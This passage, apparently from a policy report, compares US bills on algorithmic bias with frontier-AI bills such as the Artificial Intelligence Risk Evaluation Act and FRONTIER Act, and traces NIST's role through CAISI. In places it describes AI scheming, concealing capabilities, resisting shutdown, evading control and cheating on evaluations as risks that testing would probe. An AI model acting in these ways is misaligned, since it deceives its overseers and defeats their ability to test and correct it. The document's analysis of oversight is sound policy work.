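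Wyden and Clarke introduced a fourth version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had endorsed the bill since 2019, endorsed this version too (EPIC, 2025). The House version had 31 sponsors, again all Democrats. In late summer 2026, LegiScan still listed the Senate version in the Commerce Committee and the House version in the Energy and Commerce Committee (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025).

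### The senators' outlines of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, less than two weeks before Wyden reintroduced his bill. It was a short outline without legislative text. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

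The outline included much of the bias agenda. People could sue an AI company whose product violated their civil rights or privacy, and Section 230 would not protect the company. Anyone harmed by an AI decision would have a right to know that AI was involved and to have a human review it. The framework would therefore have regulated models by both their capability and their use, but the two senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

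In April 2024 Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a much narrower outline. It dealt only with AI that could help people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and did not cover discrimination. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* reproduces a passage in which they warned of misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors".

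Under the Romney group's plan, developers would notify the government before training a very large model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The licence would determine how widely they could share the model. A developer could publish a low-risk model openly, but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers. Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power would have to know who their customers were, a requirement similar to what Matheny had recommended to the House Science Committee. The senators did not choose between a new agency, an existing department and a coordinating council. In December 2024, they and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the plan. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

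### Compulsory testing in the 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million per day of violation.

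The programme would measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which the system deceives its designers or operators. Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards using techniques at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use. Much of this work would be classified.

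Developers must take part, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could receive an alarming report and still release the model. Licensing was the central idea of the senators' 2023 framework, but here it is only one of the measures the energy secretary must consider when recommending a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. The secretary must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation wanted Congress to study algorithms before regulating them. This bill would do something similar for frontier AI, except that companies would have to cooperate.

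The bill's definition of an out-of-control system could make the test results hard to interpret. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in French when its operator has told it to use English. Testers could report many such incidents without finding a system that people can no longer correct or stop. The Energy Department would need to separate minor failures from dangerous ones, and the bill does not describe how.

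The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, the summary by the legislative tracker LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), listed no later action.

### The federal bills of 2026

The House proposals of 2026 relied more on outside auditors. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

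In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced to the June draft. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by taking part without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by evading control. Like the 2025 Senate bill, the House bill covers models trained with more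 than 10^26 operations.

The duties increase with the developer's size. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when releasing it and notify the Commerce Department of a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the plan was adequate.

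Verification partly answers Hartzog's criticism of audits as box-ticking. An auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own plan can approve a company with a weak plan, whereas a verifier must judge the plan itself. But the Act sets an unusual standard by requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that persuaded its verifier of enormous benefits could justify a larger risk. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and a Commerce Department official would approve them.

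The Act also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But immunity weakens their incentive to be careful, and the main remaining check on them is the possible loss of their licence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violators could face fines of up to $10 million a day and, if they acted wilfully, up to ten years in prison. Unlike a licensing system, the act would not require permission to release a model.

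Officials could raise the coverage threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below it as algorithms become more efficient. Altman had described this problem in 2023.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the eleven would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act has the same main requirements.

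### The tools compared

The table includes both bills and proposals from testimony. "Bias-era" covers the 2019 hearings and the bills that grew out of the same concerns, including later versions.

| Tool | Bias-era record | Frontier-era record | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Algorithmic Accountability Act: the company studies effects on people | Risk Evaluation Act: government tests; FRONTIER Act: the developer's own assessments, with outside checks | Both |
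| Outside audit | Compulsory in Markey's AI Civil Rights Act; one optional form of consultation in the Algorithmic Accountability Act | FRONTIER Act: yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Both |
| Disclosure | Reports to the FTC and a public repository | Public risk plans and model reports, with redactions | Both |
| Incident reporting | No comparable duty, though companies must document complaints | 2023 framework; FRONTIER Act, within 72 hours | Frontier era |
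| Licensing | Not in the Algorithmic Accountability Act | Licences for models in the 2023 and 2024 outlines; licences for verifiers in the FRONTIER Act | Frontier era |
| Liability | FTC enforcement | 2023 framework: private lawsuits; FRONTIER Act: fines, with verifiers mostly immune | Both, in different forms |
| Whistleblower protection | Whittaker's testimony | Saunders's testimony; not in the FRONTIER Act | Both, in testimony |

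Whistleblower protection is the clearest example of a measure that witnesses in both periods requested but the main bills left out. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so employees could too, but it doesn't protect them from dismissal. Obernolte had backed a separate whistleblower bill in 2025, which may explain the omission.

### A hiring tool and a frontier model

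Both columns include assessments before use, but the work involved can be very different. If a large retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, it must assess the software because employment is a critical decision under the 2023 Act. The vendor must also assess it if the vendor is large enough.

The retailer first describes how managers used to choose applicants, what was wrong with that method and why the company needs software. It consults its own staff and outside groups, such as advocates for disabled workers, and records which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It documents where the training data came from and whether they represent the people who will apply. If the software learned from the retailer's past hires, it may have learned the preferences of past managers.

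Next it compares results across groups. For example, 600 men and 400 women might apply, and the software might recommend interviews for 180 of the men (30%) and 96 of the women (24%). Under a long-standing federal guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is usually evidence of discrimination. The women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's, so the software passes. But the Act also requires companies to consider combinations of characteristics. If 100 of the women are over 40 and the software recommends only 12 of them, their rate is 12%, against 28% for the younger women. If the men's rate is 30% at every age, the software is failing older women, and the overall rate for women hides this. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit found the same kind of problem in face analysis software.

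The retailer must also evaluate how well it tells applicants about the software and whether they can opt out, correct an error or appeal. It must try to reduce any serious harm it finds and give a reason for any that remains. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, although ordinary employment law would still apply. If the retailer doesn't know every applicant's race or disability, it can estimate from other data, such as postcodes, or document why it could not run the test.

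If a company wanted to release a frontier model, government testers under the Risk Evaluation Act would try to get dangerous help from the model and check whether it deceives its operators or interferes with attempts to shut it down. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", so the evaluator needs to know what people could do without the model. This comparison has the same purpose as the retailer's description of its old hiring method.

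A simple experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then ask both to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. If 5 of 50 succeed with the internet and 15 of 50 with the model, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. That is useful evidence, but to estimate the probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people, the evaluator would also need to estimate how many people want to attempt one, whether they could obtain the materials, and how often a good plan leads to a working weapon.

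The retailer can count what happened to 1,000 applicants, while the frontier developer has to judge the risk of an event that may never have happened. A negative result is also harder to trust for the frontier model. It could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't find the prompt that brings it out, or that the model concealed it. The Senate bill lists "hiding its true capabilities" as a form of scheming. Frontier evaluators can therefore borrow some good habits from bias audits, such as using a baseline and looking beyond averages, but not a method for estimating catastrophic risk.

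If the retailer built its ranking tool on a frontier model, that model could need both assessments, because the biological weapons tests would not measure older women's chances of an interview, and even an excellent hiring assessment would not cover weapons.

### Copied wording and common ancestors

The frontier bills borrow text most clearly from other frontier policy. The 2025 Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act both describe covered models using the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which had also appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Drafters would be unlikely to arrive independently at the same number and wording.

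The FRONTIER Act also drew on state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The House drafters did not adopt the California law's whistleblower protections. The bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches the one in New York's frontier AI law and in a 2022 federal cybersecurity law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks.

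Some of the wording dates from the years of the bias hearings. The FRONTIER Act adopts the definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill repeats most of that definition without citing it. But the 2020 law was a research strategy, and its definition resembles one that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted in 2019. Drafters borrowed a convenient description of the technology, which is weak evidence that the debate on bias taught them how to regulate it. Neither bill cites the Algorithmic Accountability Act or uses its central terms, "impact assessment" and "critical decision".

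The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions borrow heavily from corporate accounting. They refer to a "lead assessment partner" and a "material weakness", and forbid an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. Buolamwini's audits, by contrast, did not depend on the companies' cooperation. A frontier auditor would see far more, including confidential records, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The bill's immunity for verifiers uses a definition of wilful misconduct taken from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

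Witnesses often referred to older systems of regulation. Marcus cited the approval of new medicines, Amodei compared powerful models to cars and aeroplanes, and Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international oversight. The agency inspects nuclear facilities in member countries but does not license reactors, so Altman's example fits his call for international standards better than his proposal for licences.

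Environmental review, one of Whittaker's models for impact assessments, requires a federal agency to study a project's effects but generally doesn't forbid it from approving a harmful project. The Algorithmic Accountability Act mostly works this way, and so does the 2025 Senate bill, which requires a developer to take part in testing but not to pass. This resemblance does not show that one bill inspired the other, because such procedural duties were common long before either bill.

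Drug regulation is stricter, since the manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The 2023 and 2024 outlines are closer to this approach. Researchers on bias had considered it too, and in 2020 Buolamwini and three colleagues proposed a federal office for facial recognition modeled partly on the Food and Drug Administration. The idea of licensing could therefore have reached Congress through research on bias or on frontier risk, and the comparison with drugs is too obvious for its use to show which.

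Tourassi proposed that the Energy Department's national laboratories test medical algorithms, and six years later Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a bill that would have the department test frontier models. The similarity alone doesn't show influence. A drafter could have known of Tourassi's idea, but the laboratories' experience with nuclear weapons and classified research is a much simpler explanation, and the bill provides for classified testing.

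The best evidence that frontier proposals inherited ideas from the bias agenda comes from 2023. Blumenthal suggested NIST-style scorecards for chatbots, and his framework with Hawley combined licences for powerful models with civil rights liability and human review. But a senator's concern for civil rights may have come from his wider political record rather than from the AI hearings. The later frontier bills contain much less from the bias agenda, although one has the same two sponsors as the framework.

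### What did not carry over

The most obvious omission from the frontier bills is a list of protected characteristics. The 2023 Act requires companies to consider characteristics including race, sex, age, disability, religion and veteran status when testing performance. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill counts a "significant erosion of civil liberties" among possible incidents, which evaluators could interpret to include discrimination, but the bill does not require separate results for each group.

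Provisions for people to challenge a decision also disappeared. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make a company evaluate its appeals process but would not clearly guarantee an appeal. The AI Civil Rights Act and the 2023 framework went further by proposing a right to human review. The FRONTIER Act requires only that a developer's public report explain how to contact the company.

Bills about catastrophes have good reason to leave out appeals. A job applicant can ask an employer to reconsider, but an appeal cannot undo a pandemic, so the protection has to come earlier. Dropping consultation is harder to defend. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have companies consult representatives of the people their systems affect. The frontier bills rely on government officials, technical experts and auditors, though people living near a laboratory or power station might also have something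 to contribute about the risks they face.

The largest change is in which systems the law would cover. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would cover a simple formula if an employer used it to reject applicants, while the frontier bills would exclude the formula but cover a very large model whatever its intended use. Regulating by capability addresses Hirono's objection about general-purpose models. But it misses harm from small systems, and the FRONTIER Act's focus on a single deadly or very costly incident excludes harm that accumulates through separate decisions, such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting a million people.

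The FRONTIER Act's sponsors left algorithmic bias largely to other laws. The bill would block new state rules on catastrophic risk for AI developers. States could still apply civil rights law to companies that use AI, provided they did not impose duties on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. A state could therefore require a retailer to test its hiring software for bias, but it is less clear how much the state could demand of the company that built the model.

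## NIST as the agency both agendas relied on

The bills on bias and on frontier risk have little wording in common, but members of Congress have repeatedly given work on both subjects to NIST. The agency is part of the Commerce Department and dates from 1901, when Congress wanted reliable national weights and measures. It runs laboratories and writes voluntary technical standards. It cannot fine a company or take a product off the market, which makes it easy for both parties to support. Committee boundaries also helped, because the House Science Committee, which held AI hearings in 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2023, oversees NIST and federal research but has no general authority over private business. Giving NIST a task was therefore the simplest way for the committee's members to act on what they had heard.

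### The face recognition tests

NIST came to algorithmic bias through its work on identifying people. It has worked with the FBI on fingerprints since the 1960s and has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. A developer sends NIST its software, and NIST runs it on government photographs that the developer has never seen. NIST then publishes the results under the developer's name. No law requires companies to take part, but a good score helps them sell to police forces and border agencies.

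Face recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The consequences depend on the use. If a passport gate compares a traveller with one stored photograph, a false positive lets an impostor through. If police search a database for a suspect, a false positive can put an innocent person under investigation.

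In December 2019 NIST published the largest study of whether these errors affect different groups equally. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Police had recorded race with the mugshots, but for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute.

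False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Among the immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Among the American mugshots, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians and also high for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

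A 100-fold difference in false match rates matters because a customer normally sets one threshold for everybody. If that threshold wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of Eastern European men, it wrongly matches one in 100 pairs from a group whose rate is 100 times higher, so an impostor from that group is much more likely to get through the gate.

The exceptions included many algorithms from Chinese developers, which had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training photographs matter, although the researchers did not test for causes. In database searches, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The Security Industry Association (2020), whose lobbyist Jake Parker testified to the House Oversight Committee, made this its main point, arguing that the technology performed "far more effectively" across groups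 than had been widely reported. That is fair for the best software, but most of the algorithms did show differences, and NIST did not study which ones police forces were using.

Charles Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, testified at the Oversight Committee's second and third hearings on facial recognition. In June 2019 he could offer mainly general results. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of database searches, down from 4% four years earlier. By January 2020 he had the demographic report, which covered face matching rather than the gender-guessing software examined in the academic audits.

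But the error rates Romine presented could not settle how much error members should tolerate in an arrest, let alone whether police should scan crowds at all.

### The 2020 Act and the risk framework

Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, who had led the two parties at the House Science Committee's June 2019 hearing on the ethics of AI, introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March 2020. Congress attached it to the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed over other provisions. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate completed the override. Most members never voted on the AI provisions separately, so the vote margin is poor evidence of what they thought about bias.

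The Act directed NIST to support standards and guidelines for testing training data and applications for bias. It also gave the agency two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions of terms such as safety, privacy, fairness and robustness. The framework could not require anyone to use a particular product or solution. Congress authorised $64 million for this work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025. An authorisation only permits later funding, and Congress often provides less.

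NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it had done nearly all the work before that release. The framework groups an organisation's recommended tasks under four headings: deciding who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), working out where and on whom it will use a system ("map"), testing the system ("measure") and acting on the results ("manage"). It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security and privacy. The last is "fair, with harmful bias managed".

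NIST treats bias more broadly here than in its face recognition tests. It distinguishes three kinds: systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions and society; statistical bias, such as an unrepresentative sample; and human bias in how people interpret a system's output. In a hiring tool, for instance, past managers may have favoured men, the data may include too few older applicants, and a recruiter may trust a high score too readily. None of these requires an intention to discriminate. NIST also warns that removing harmful bias does not by itself make a system fair, since people with disabilities might still be unable to use it. It asks organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results but sets no maximum gap between groups.

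NIST's framework covers extreme risk, though it does not single out weapons or loss of control. Where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. The wording is stricter than that of the 2025 Senate bill on frontier models, which sets no standard that models must pass, but a company could ignore NIST's advice without penalty.

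### The 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, covered both discrimination and "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. The order required NIST to write guidelines for these models on safety and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

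The order gave most of the work on discrimination to departments that already dealt with civil rights, housing and employment. NIST's part was mainly to help federal agencies carry out minimum safeguards for their own use of AI, including checks for algorithmic discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. The order therefore gave NIST a role on both subjects, but a much more central one on dangerous models.

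The main mandatory part of Biden's executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for military supply, rather than on NIST's powers. It required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. NIST's guidelines would have set the method for some of those tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left NIST's guidance in place.

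NIST did put the two agendas side by side in one document, a July 2024 supplement to the framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its twelve risks include both harmful bias and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The document is long and its suggestions are general, but it shows that a framework built largely in the bias years could be extended to frontier risk without much difficulty.

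The government announced the US AI Safety Institute within NIST at a summit in Britain two days after Biden signed the order. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, records an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 organisations. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested a model before its release, and in early 2025 the institute issued a second draft of its guidelines on misuse of powerful models. Congress had passed no law creating the institute, so the next administration could redirect it at will.

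### From safety to security

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Most of the technical work continued under the new name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both American and foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, said the challenge for lawmakers was to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

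In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the risk framework. The clearest target is a passage that asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. The list did not include algorithmic bias or fairness, so NIST could follow the instruction literally and still keep most of the framework's material on discrimination. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for applying it to critical infrastructure.

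Under the plan, CAISI would also test frontier models for risks to national security and examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's views. The examination of Chinese models looks for bias in the everyday sense of political slant, not for whether a system treats one group of people worse than another.

The page is called "Super intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change makes official documents harder to read because agencies now use "superintelligence" for any AI, while most researchers use it for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

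NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which do not include work on discrimination. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for backdoors and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

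The centre has become more important to the companies but less stable as an institution. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The government also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Action Plan, according to the announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But one director left within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

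In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The centre has continued to publish some research, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes it as having stopped. NIST's list of the centre's output includes later work on Chinese models, and on 24 November the centre released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 2027. The centre has evidently found it easier to publish methods and findings about foreign models than findings about American ones.

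The same Associated Press story, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

The June order also moved part of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under it, the NSA director sets a classified threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models pass it. The government then asks the developers for access up to 30 days before they give the models to selected early users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes using independent assessors from federally funded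 research centres and having NIST publish the criteria for choosing the early users. Publishing them would return NIST to its older role of writing public standards that other agencies apply.

### How much frontier testing inherited

NIST's move from face recognition to frontier models is the most direct institutional link between the two agendas. Testing is still voluntary, and companies take part because they value NIST's judgement. NIST also still uses data that developers have not seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that will grade AI models on exclusive data. Hidden data matter even more for language models than for face recognition, since a model may have memorised any test that has appeared online.

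Elham Tabassi developed NIST's measure of fingerprint quality and led the work on the risk framework before she became the Safety Institute's chief technology officer. Her work linked biometric testing, trustworthy AI and frontier models, but she left government in 2025. The institute also had to recruit people with very different backgrounds, such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who had worked at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

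Legal authority is a third link. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House Science Committee bill, would give the centre a basis in law by amending the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. This would add frontier testing to the law that first directed NIST to work on bias in AI. The centre did not need the 2020 act to start, because its agreements with companies could rest on general powers to cooperate in research that Congress had given federal laboratories in the 1980s.

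NIST's testers now measure almost entirely different things. In face recognition tests, NIST knows the right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable set of known answers, and the model may also cheat. The centre's research blog includes an article about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, a problem that never arose with face recognition software.

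The experts also differ. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of risk in chemistry developed through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Writing such a test takes chemists, who have little use for the methods of demographic comparison. The Information Technology Laboratory, which ran the 2019 study, still handles face recognition and shares responsibility for the Action Plan with the centre.

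The purpose of NIST's testing has changed the most. NIST published its face recognition results by company name so that buyers and the public could compare products. Frontier testing serves national security first, and a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous, so some secrecy is reasonable. But that secrecy means outsiders cannot check the work as easily as the Security Industry Association could check NIST's face recognition report and dispute its interpretation.

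NIST would probably have received the frontier work even without the bias hearings, although the risk framework would have looked different. Brockman had already encouraged a NIST role in 2018, and the success of NIST's voluntary 2014 cybersecurity framework with business gave Congress a model for the AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation dates NIST's work on frontier AI to the first Trump administration. The work in those years concerned trustworthy AI in general, but the agency's role in AI standards came from a 2019 order by Trump as well as from the Science Committee. The bias agenda was one of several reasons for choosing NIST, and it made the later assignment easier by giving the agency experience, definitions and a legal mandate.

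### Measurement and binding rules

Critics can reasonably object that NIST let Congress respond to both agendas without regulating anyone. The Associated Press contrasted AI with cars. The government sets compulsory safety standards for cars, and federal testers crash them and publish the results. AI companies agree to share details of their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 Trump asked them to undertake "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that the White House had not published even the voluntary testing framework it had finished in August.

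Committee work in 2026 supports the criticism. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill on the centre and approved several others. One of the others would have NIST run a pilot for voluntary resources on documenting AI models, and another would have it set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), places the centre in a title whose heading begins with "voluntary".

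The counterargument is that regulators need to measure a danger before they can write sensible rules about it. Brockman made a version of this argument in 2018, and Clark used similar reasoning when he called for NIST benchmarks in 2019. A law that required models to be "safe" without an agreed test would leave companies unsure how to comply, and might favor those with the best lawyers. Amodei, who wanted compulsory testing, still told senators in 2023 that the tests were at an early stage.

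This reply is much stronger for frontier models than for facial recognition. By the end of 2019 NIST could measure face-matching errors very precisely for each demographic group, yet nearly seven years later Congress had still not set a limit on those errors for police use, because of disagreement about policy. For frontier models, the missing measurements do make it hard to set a pass mark. But Congress could still require companies to submit their models for testing, report incidents or protect whistleblowers while the science develops, and the main frontier bills would do some of this.

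The history of car safety also weakens the claim that measurement has to come before regulation. Congress authorized federal safety standards in 1966, but the government began publishing crash-test ratings only in the late 1970s. The early standards borrowed heavily from specifications that engineers and government buyers already used. But regulators improved their tests after they had legal authority, when car makers had a strong reason to take part.

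If measurement comes first, Congress has funded it poorly. The centre gets up to $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At a hearing in January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million at the June meeting, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

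## Whether bias and frontier risk competed for Congress's attention

Congress could have NIST work on both subjects by authorising more money and staff. Committee time is harder to expand, because a hearing slot used for biological weapons cannot also go to hiring software. Some critics of biased systems say that, from 2023, warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from bias. Far fewer people have made the opposite complaint, that hearings on bias delayed attention to advanced AI between 2019 and 2022. Either claim needs evidence that one subject lost attention because of the other.

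### Did the bias hearings delay attention to advanced AI?

Hardly anyone has argued outright that bias and frontier risk competed for Congress's attention, but there is a reasonable case that they did. OpenAI's testimony to the House Science Committee shifted from AGI in 2018 to biased and unreliable systems in 2019, and only two members asked about advanced AI at the 2019 hearing. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, and no committee appears to have held a hearing on what that growth implied. If Congress had funded the measurement of AI progress that Brockman wanted in 2018, the government would have had five years of practice by 2023, when Amodei told senators that safety tests were in their infancy.

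Congress did lose time on AGI, but it is hard to blame the bias hearings, because members had shown so little interest in AGI for them to displace. Even at the 2018 hearing on AGI, most members asked about other things. Republicans also controlled the Senate until January 2021, so its committee chairs were free to ignore the priorities of House Democrats, yet no Senate committee appears to have held a hearing on general intelligence in 2019 or 2020.

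Schiff studied the executive branch, reading 63 documents on AI policy from 2016 to 2020 that the government had collected on AI.gov, about 2,300 pages in all. He labelled each relevant paragraph by the problem it described, the solution it proposed and the frame it used, meaning how it presented AI as an issue. He found the ethics frame in 57 documents and the innovation frame in 59. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and competition between countries in four.

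Ethics was often prominent in introductions and mission statements but much less so in recommendations. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, yet together with inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values, they made up only about 16% of all mentions of problems. Privacy, transparency and trust received more attention. Schiff suggests that officials thought some ethical problems had technical fixes, and that they often justified work on trust or transparency as a way to get the public to adopt AI. More than half of the solutions he counted fell into four categories: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and training workers.

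Schiff also looked for the events and warnings that officials cited as reasons to act. Scandals over biased software and the well-known fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking rarely appeared. Most of these documents date from the Trump administration, which did not share the House Democrats' agenda, and their authors still ignored the long-term danger. Economic growth, if anything, was crowding out AGI in these documents, and it also took precedence over bias. The study is limited because one person did all the coding, "ethics" covers much more than bias, and Schiff did not study hearings.

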